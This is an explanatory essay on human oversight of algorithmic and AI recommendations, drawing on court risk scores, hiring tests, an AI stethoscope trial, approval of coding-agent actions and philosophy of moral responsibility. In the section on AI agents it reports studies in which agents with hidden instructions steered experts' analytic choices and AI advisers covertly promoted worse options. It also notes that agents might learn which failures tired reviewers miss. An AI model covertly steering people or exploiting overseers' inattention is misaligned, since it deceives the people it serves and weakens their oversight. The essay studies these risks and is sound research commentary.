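The JAMA essay in favour of AI without a physician also cites algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, the essay says that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The claim about experts agrees with what Logg and colleagues found among professional forecasters. But the share of studies that find aversion does not show how often reviewers reject good advice at work or how much harm this does.

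Letting people adjust an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it. In later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose an imperfect model more often if they could change its forecasts, even by only a few points. A tight limit keeps the possible harm small, because an adjustment of at most five points cannot make any forecast more than five points worse. This option is harder to offer when the output is a choice between two actions, such as releasing or detaining someone, because a judge who disagrees with the recommendation has no small adjustment to make.

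### Judges and risk scores

In many American courts, software scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. After Kentucky required these assessments, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). The figures come from the law professor Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

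The decline shows that judges departed from the tool's recommendations more often over time, but not that they were wrong to or did so by reflex. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges often departed from a recommendation because they gave criminal history or the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did, which is a disagreement about the evidence even if the judges were mistaken.

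Judges may also use the scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to manage competing institutional pressures. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Kentucky study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

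To tell whether overrides help, researchers must know what would have happened without them. This is difficult because a person in jail cannot miss court, so nobody sees whether a judge was right to detain them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem using cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Cases there reached judges almost at random, and some judges released more people than others. The researchers used the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to help estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released similar defendants instead of detaining them.

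They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order does as well as the algorithm on this test.

The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain. Their overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% outperformed it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

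These judges do not seem to have acted by reflex, even though overrides that are no better than random look statistically like habitual ones. They followed most recommendations, and their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detain. Many seem to have considered each case but given weight to the wrong things. The catch rate and false-override rate cannot distinguish a reviewer who never reads the file from one who reads it carefully and draws useless conclusions. Fewer false alarms would help only the first reviewer.

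### Managers and hiring tests

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs such as data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whomever they liked, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant.

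The firms cared most about how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays 6% to 7% shorter for a manager one standard deviation above the average in exceptions. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average number of exceptions, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

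A manager might reasonably have preferred a productive worker who would leave early. The researchers also had data on hourly output for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no evidence that exceptions improved it. But they had no data on job offers, so a manager whose best applicants had all declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test.

Hoffman and colleagues tried to address this by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over applicants rated green stayed about 14% longer than red applicants whom managers had hired ahead of them, and yellow ones about 12% longer. The difference between green and yellow applicants was only about 4% and could have been due to chance. The managers usually did not supervise the people they hired, which would have made it hard to learn from their mistakes. Their judgement might be more useful in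 jobs that demand more skill.

### A tool that doctors stopped using

A reviewer can also avoid recommendations by leaving the system switched off, which is disuse without any override. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports TRICORDER, a trial that gave doctors in British general practices a stethoscope whose AI listens to the heart for 15 seconds and checks for signs of three conditions, including heart failure. The trial randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and 109 to continue as usual. After a year, the practices with stethoscopes had found no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio for new diagnoses 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

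The stethoscope was used too rarely to have much chance of making a difference. Its 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. Their practices had 701,933 registered patients, so this was fewer than two examinations per 100 patients. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, after 12 months 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently.

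Distrust may have contributed. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the people whom the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, so doctors who followed up these results would have seen many false alarms. But the researchers blame practical obstacles. Kelshiker told Health Tech World, in *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026), that the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with electronic records. A doctor could stop using the device for either of these reasons without having judged its advice.

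The British Heart Foundation also reports that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure, but this does not show what full use would have achieved. StatsChat (2026) points out that the comparison used a selected group of controls and included only about half of the patients examined with the device, because the researchers could not link the rest to their records. Doctors may also have chosen to use the device on patients whose hearts they were already worried about.

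### What makes an override useful

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. A fault had made the software read some parts of a family's history as zero. Staff declined to investigate 34% of the referrals whose displayed score triggered the "mandatory" recommendation to investigate. Among the subset whose correct score would not have triggered it, they declined 43%.

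Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. This seems to have been good judgement, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

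The staff were well placed to catch this fault. They heard the caller's account themselves and could open the original records, so they could still see a history that was missing from the score. They had also learned to screen calls before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after its introduction will do as well. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the software should have displayed, so their results provide less evidence about whether staff could correct the model's own mistakes about a family.

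A better outcome after an override is not always evidence of good judgement either. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parolees reoffended less when officers supervised them more closely than the algorithm recommended. The officers may have recognised people who needed more supervision, as the staff in Allegheny did. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending among almost anyone, in which case the officers would have appeared to succeed even if they had chosen parolees at random.

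Angelova and colleagues' comparison of good and bad judges avoids this problem because it holds the release rate constant. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

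They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores. This did not detectably improve outcomes, because one defendant's crime is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do.

Useful overrides therefore depend on information that the algorithm lacks or has misread, as in the broken leg example, and on the reviewer knowing whether that information predicts the outcome. Good and bad judges alike had information about the defendant's circumstances, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The good judges also had about as many years of experience as the others. The one notable difference in background was that the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

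## Approving work that an AI agent has done

An AI agent works towards a goal in many steps, such as searching files, running calculations and writing a report, whereas a label on a brain scan is a single recommendation about one case. A person may approve each action before the agent takes it, approve the finished work, or both.

Suppose a bank gives a credit officer an agent that collects an applicant's documents, decides which income to count, picks similar borrowers for comparison and drafts a refusal. The officer reads only the agent's account of this work. To check the refusal properly, the officer would need to know about choices that the draft may not mention, such as leaving out a yearly bonus. If the agent also asks permission before opening each file, the officer may face hundreds of requests a day, most of them trivial.

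### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The distinction fits the officer's position. In their model, a manager and a subordinate can each work to learn which projects are good. A manager who has learned nothing does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, because a project picked blindly could be a disaster. The manager can still refuse, but the subordinate has the real authority. Overloaded managers learn less about each project and so lose more control.

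*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that in research teams that include AI, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. It treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader says that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it.

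Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, finds that users decide what to build and the agent decides how. The agent's choices can also determine the result, so users may not be making all the important decisions.

### An agent with a hidden preference

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment.

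Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. On the way to a recommendation, participants had to make four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

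| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |

An expert could defend either option in each row. For example, if the advice helps farms cut costs without growing more, only the first measure of productivity shows a gain. The better option depends on what the cooperative wants.

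For each participant, coin flips determined which option the agent favoured in each decision and which final recommendation it favoured. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to argue for those options honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference therefore raised an option's probability of being chosen by 72 percentage points, from about 14% to about 86%.

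Many participants probably had no opinion of their own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent opposed it, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them.

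The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a weaker effect. It shifted participants' recommendations by 17 points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the recommendation also depended on the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences in those decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion without arguing for it, although 50 people are too few to establish how strongly.

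Afterwards, participants usually recalled their decisions correctly, and just over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They were not necessarily hiding anything, since a good argument is still good if it came from an agent. But someone reading their answers could not have told how much the agent had contributed.

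The 86% shows how far an agent can lead experts when instructed to take a side, and ordinary agents may lead them less. The study used a single task with synthetic data, and no real farms depended on the answer. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Their results do not distinguish participants whom the agent persuaded from those who simply went along with it.

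### Why agreement matters when nobody is wrong

None of this agreement was an error, because neither option was wrong. A participant without a strong view could reasonably accept a competent suggestion, much like the uninformed manager in Aghion and Tirole's model. The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that have right answers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

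The agreement matters because other people rely on the analyst's signature. A board would take such a report as an expert's judgement about what to measure and which farms to count, even though coin flips had settled most of those questions. If a farmer asked why the cooperative had ended the service, the analyst could give a reason for each choice but might not realise that the opposite choices were just as defensible and could have saved the service. As Turner notes, an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered. A colleague who checked the analysis only for mistakes would find nothing wrong with those choices.

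The agent in this study argued honestly, but people may also fail to notice when an adviser works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. In financial decisions, they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants called them helpful. One option was designed to be best, so participants who followed this advice made an ordinary commission error.

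### Approvals that are not independent

Organisations often ask for a second opinion because two people are unlikely to share blind spots. This is less true if both use the same agent. According to KIberblick, when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran an agent without telling it to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) also found that agents meant to represent different people gave answers more alike than the people's own answers.

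Suppose three analysts work separately on a choice between two defensible options, and each follows the agent 86% of the time. If the agent favours the same option in all three sessions, the analysts will all agree about 64% of the time, compared with 25% if each tossed a coin. Their agreement would look like confirmation but would mostly reflect the agent's preference. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

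Errors can spread when several people rely on the same summary. If an agent's summary leaves out a problem and five managers approve the work after reading only the summary, all five will miss it.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask users to approve individual actions, such as running a command that deletes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and says that frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

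Most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. A better test of care is how people respond to a dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of all requests. If the testers rejected safe commands about that often, then late in a session a command's danger hardly affected their decisions.

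This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at risk, and developers might take more care with their own databases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the results, which it published to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

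By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let the agent run some commands without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. These figures do not track individual users over time, so they do not show whether people approve actions more readily with experience.

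People seem to treat larger decisions differently. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. These rejections suggest that people had read the plans, though a rejection may only mean that the user preferred another approach.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that the job requires. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging each step, keeping track of the plan and anticipating harm, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. People then take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the underlying work and can lose their skill at it.

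Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, one that did not exist in the industrial plants Bainbridge studied. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make users even less likely to look closely. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss.

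They propose six kinds of measures:

- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve, for example by having them record their own view first or say what evidence would change their mind.
- Decision design reserves approval for actions that need judgement, groups related actions into one review and leaves mechanical checks to software.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of inattention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. It can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
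- Training includes regular practice at the task without AI.
- Workload and scheduling measures include breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts.
- Role design gives oversight to people who have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving the work, and removes output targets that discourage scrutiny.

The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its evidence of harm comes from other studies, and the colonoscopy research shows that the evidence for deskilling is still uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

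They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a complicated plan unfolds. This difference explains why adapting may be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. They answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem by arguing that tired people rarely study explanations closely and may trust the agent more just because it provides them. They also reject the idea that training agents on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because such training depends on people approving the right things.

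Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, also thinks people get worse at approving agents' actions when they do it repeatedly. He told The Register that they will do well at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compares this to alert fatigue among emergency-room staff.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, logs record whom it acted for, and that person remains responsible for the result. Narrow permissions and automated safeguards replace human approval of each step. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that human approval slows those agents down.

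The results from Anthropic's testers support Brandwine's claim about repeated approval, although both companies would benefit from fewer approvals. Naming a responsible person settles who must answer for an outage, but catching errors and preventing outages still depend on the permissions and safeguards. A person who could not have foreseen what the agent did may also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

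### Approving a few consequential steps

Organisations can ask people to approve fewer of an agent's actions without dropping approval entirely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

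Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, four of them irreversible, and its user has 20 minutes for review. Dividing the time equally allows six seconds per action, but reviewing only the irreversible ones allows five minutes each, which may be enough to open the relevant file or ask a colleague. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works much like this, using automated checks for all his own coding but approving actions himself when the work affects other teams. Anthropic promotes automated checks but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

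Consequential steps are harder to identify when they involve judgement. Choosing to measure crop yield per hectare deletes nothing, and anyone could rerun the analysis with the other measure, so a filter for dangerous actions would not catch it. Yet such choices seem to have influenced what participants told the cooperative's board. The agent would therefore also have to stop at choices that could change the conclusion. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask for the user's view first or present the best argument for each option.

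Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that an agent record what would have changed each consequential choice. In the farming study, the agent might have written that it chose yield per hectare because land was scarce, but would have chosen yield per unit of cost if money had been the main constraint. The board could then say whether land or money was the main constraint. A reviewer could also change that condition and check whether the agent's choice changed as predicted. This would help expose explanations written only to win approval. However, Lumbroso's examples of successful delegation come from his own projects and do not test whether the method improves decisions.

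The Singapore Consensus would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. A long record of approvals is poor evidence of reliability if reviewers gave them out of habit, so an organisation would need to audit a sample of the work or plant errors in it to see whether reviewers catch them.

Reducing the number of approvals also helps only if the person can judge the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may be due to less able participants delegating more.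 Organisations should still plan for careful review like the experts' to take up some of the time that the agent saves.

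## Who is morally responsible for a decision made on a machine's advice

A credit officer who signs off on an AI agent's draft refusal after reading only its summary has formally made the decision but may have had little influence over it. If the refusal is wrong, the officer may not deserve all the blame, and it is not obvious who deserves the rest. Some philosophers think such cases may leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody meets the ordinary conditions of blame.

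### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) applied the idea to machines that learn. People normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not. Both rules depend on control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.

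Learning machines weaken this control because their behaviour keeps changing after they leave the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program to that building. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so an error does not show that anyone built it badly.

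In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that if such a weapon kills people who are trying to surrender, it is unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a choice they neither made nor controlled, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

Neither argument is mainly about reviewers. Matthias does consider one, in a footnote about a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsies. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which Matthias calls the "trivial solution". He rejects it because the program is meant for places that have no expert. But a hospital with its own radiologists does have experts, so it faces a gap only if they cannot fairly take the blame either. Applied to reviewers, the argument goes like this:

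1. A person is to blame for a harmful decision only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, enough about it.
2. A reviewer whose system is fast, opaque and usually right may lack both control and knowledge.
3. The people who built, bought and managed the system did not make the particular decision and could not have foreseen it.
4. Blaming the system itself makes no sense.
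5. So nobody is fully to blame.

Few people dispute the premise that blaming the system makes no sense, though the other premises are more doubtful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that anger and praise are appropriate only toward something they can affect. It leaves open whether future machines might qualify.

### How much control and knowledge does a reviewer have?

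Control comes in degrees. The same chapter compares a soldier who shoots a suspect with a pistol and one who orders a drone to fire after it reports finding the suspect. If the drone has a manufacturing fault and kills someone else, the second soldier is still partly responsible, but less so than someone who had identified the target personally. A radiologist who has both the images and a label is closer to the first soldier, while a credit officer who sees only an agent's summary is closer to the second.

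*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how losing control affects people's own sense of responsibility. The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI let them select from all six actions or from only four, two or one. It always left a correct action available, except in the last emergency, when every action led to a crash.

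Afterwards, people who could select only one action felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. They did not hold the developer more responsible. People with four or six options felt no more responsible than people with two.

People with one option could still reject it, like a reviewer with an "approve" and a "reject" button. But rejecting everything did not save the drone, and people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. They warn that designers might be tempted to offer such choices, and argue that these do not make an overseer morally responsible.

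Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. In the last emergency, people with six options were no more able to prevent the crash than people with one. The people with six options had made more mistakes in the earlier emergencies, which may partly explain why they felt more responsible. Onlookers seem to judge in a similar way. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people rated a human's responsibility for a legal decision at 5.56 out of 7 when AI was little involved and 3.87 when it was heavily involved.

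Ignorance excuses a reviewer only if they could not reasonably have known better. A radiologist who misses a bleed because they did not bother to open the earlier scans is to blame for not knowing what those scans showed. If the hospital allows ten seconds per patient, the radiologist may be just as ignorant, but whoever set the schedule is largely at fault.

### Blame for earlier choices

Builders and managers may be to blame for a particular decision even if they did not make it. People can be to blame for what happens after they lose control if they are to blame for losing it. Philosophers call this tracing, because they follow responsibility back to an earlier choice.

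*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but is responsible for the injury because they knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, even though the officer has no control over the child's shots. The chapter concludes that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, can be responsible in the same way.

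Reviewers usually did not choose the system they use. If, for example, a hospital buys a system and tells its radiologists to use it, tracing responsibility back to earlier choices leads mostly to the hospital. It can still lead to a radiologist who skipped the training or volunteered for more cases than they could read.

Tracing also answers much of the claim about foresight. A hospital that buys a system with 99% accuracy knows that about one label in 100 will be wrong. Not knowing which one doesn't excuse the hospital, just as not knowing when the seizure would come doesn't excuse the driver. According to the chapter, a responsibility gap is still possible if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

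However, foreseeing a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy for taking it. A healthy, careful driver also knows that any trip could end in an accident. Suppose the hospital tested the system on its own patients and found that radiologists missed fewer bleeds with it than without it. Using it was then the right choice, and it is hard to see why anyone would deserve blame for the remaining errors. The chapter describes people who take a risk as responsible for the result, but only in the sense that they are candidates for punishment, which they may not receive. It would go too far to say that they are all at fault.

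### Organisations and groups

An organisation may be to blame for a decision even when none of its members knew enough to be blamed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible in its own right if it can form judgements about its choices and control what it does. For example, a hospital's records might show that its software fails on older patients, although no employee has seen all the figures. The hospital could still be to blame, because it could have set up a procedure for comparing them. Sceptics doubt that blaming the hospital is more than shorthand for blaming particular managers, but on either view the hospital or its managers are responsible.

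People are still responsible for a harm when many of them contributed to it. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made the danger worse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that although it is hard to work out how much each person was responsible for, this does not mean that nobody was responsible.

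One person's blame also need not reduce another's. If two people independently ignore the same alarm and either could have prevented a death, each may be fully to blame. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a formula from earlier research that treats causal responsibility similarly. A person's score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, needed to make this person's action decisive.

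Suppose three managers all approve a wrongful loan refusal. If one objection would have stopped it, each manager's approval was decisive, so N is 0 and each scores 1. If two objections were needed, one other manager would have had to object before any manager's vote could change the outcome, so N is 1 and each scores ½. The scores total 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so adding approvers does not necessarily reduce anyone's score.

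### Answering without being at fault

Some harms are nobody's fault, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that this need not be a serious problem. People blame one another partly to prevent a harm from happening again and partly to affirm the victim's worth. A programmer can prevent a repeat by correcting the software, without anyone being punished, and a funeral can affirm the victim's worth.

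This argument is incomplete, because someone must have a reason to pay the programmer, and a funeral does not tell a family why the hospital missed a bleed. But an organisation can owe people an explanation, an apology and a repair without being at fault, just as a shop should replace a faulty kettle that it had no reason to suspect. An organisation can therefore be accountable even when no one is to blame.

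### Moral crumple zones

In practice, the more common danger may be that too much blame falls on the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation because the operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them raised the nose until the wings stalled. Lowering it would have saved the aircraft, but the stall warning was misleading. It went silent when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings, and started again whenever a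 pilot lowered the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

French investigators described a combination of causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, officially only the pilot can be at fault.

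By Elish's own account, the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so they had some control over the outcome. To call someone a moral crumple zone, we therefore need to show that they received more blame than their control over the accident justified, not just that the accident had other causes.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder test of the idea. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test car that was driving itself hit her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* summarises the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents. The board's full report reconstructs the last few seconds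 before the crash.

| Time before impact | Car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Has not yet taken over |
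| 0.02 seconds | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It repeatedly reclassified Herzberg, each time discarding the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict her path. According to the NTSB, Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, and the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reports that in Volvo's simulations, the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 tests.

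These facts make Vasquez look like a moral crumple zone, but Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that an attentive operator would "likely have had enough time" to react. The investigators named Vasquez's distraction by a personal phone as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight. The board's chairman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

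Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty and received three years of supervised probation, while prosecutors declined to charge the company. Authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show. The defence said the show was playing on another phone and Vasquez was looking at a work messaging program. It also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by not putting a second employee in the car.

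Vasquez and Uber were both to blame for the crash in Tempe, so there was no responsibility gap. Vasquez could have watched the road and had agreed to, and Uber had given one person a monitoring job that people were known to do badly. Vasquez was a moral crumple zone only to the extent that punishing the operator let Uber's managers escape the blame they deserved.

### Meaningful human control

If blame is to reach the right people, someone has to design the system so that it can. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for this in 2018, as an account of "meaningful human control":

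- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone had reason to want the car to brake for a person in the road, with or without a crosswalk, but it could not respond properly to that reason. The car may have met the tracing condition if the engineers who added the one-second pause understood its effects and knew that they could be answerable for them.

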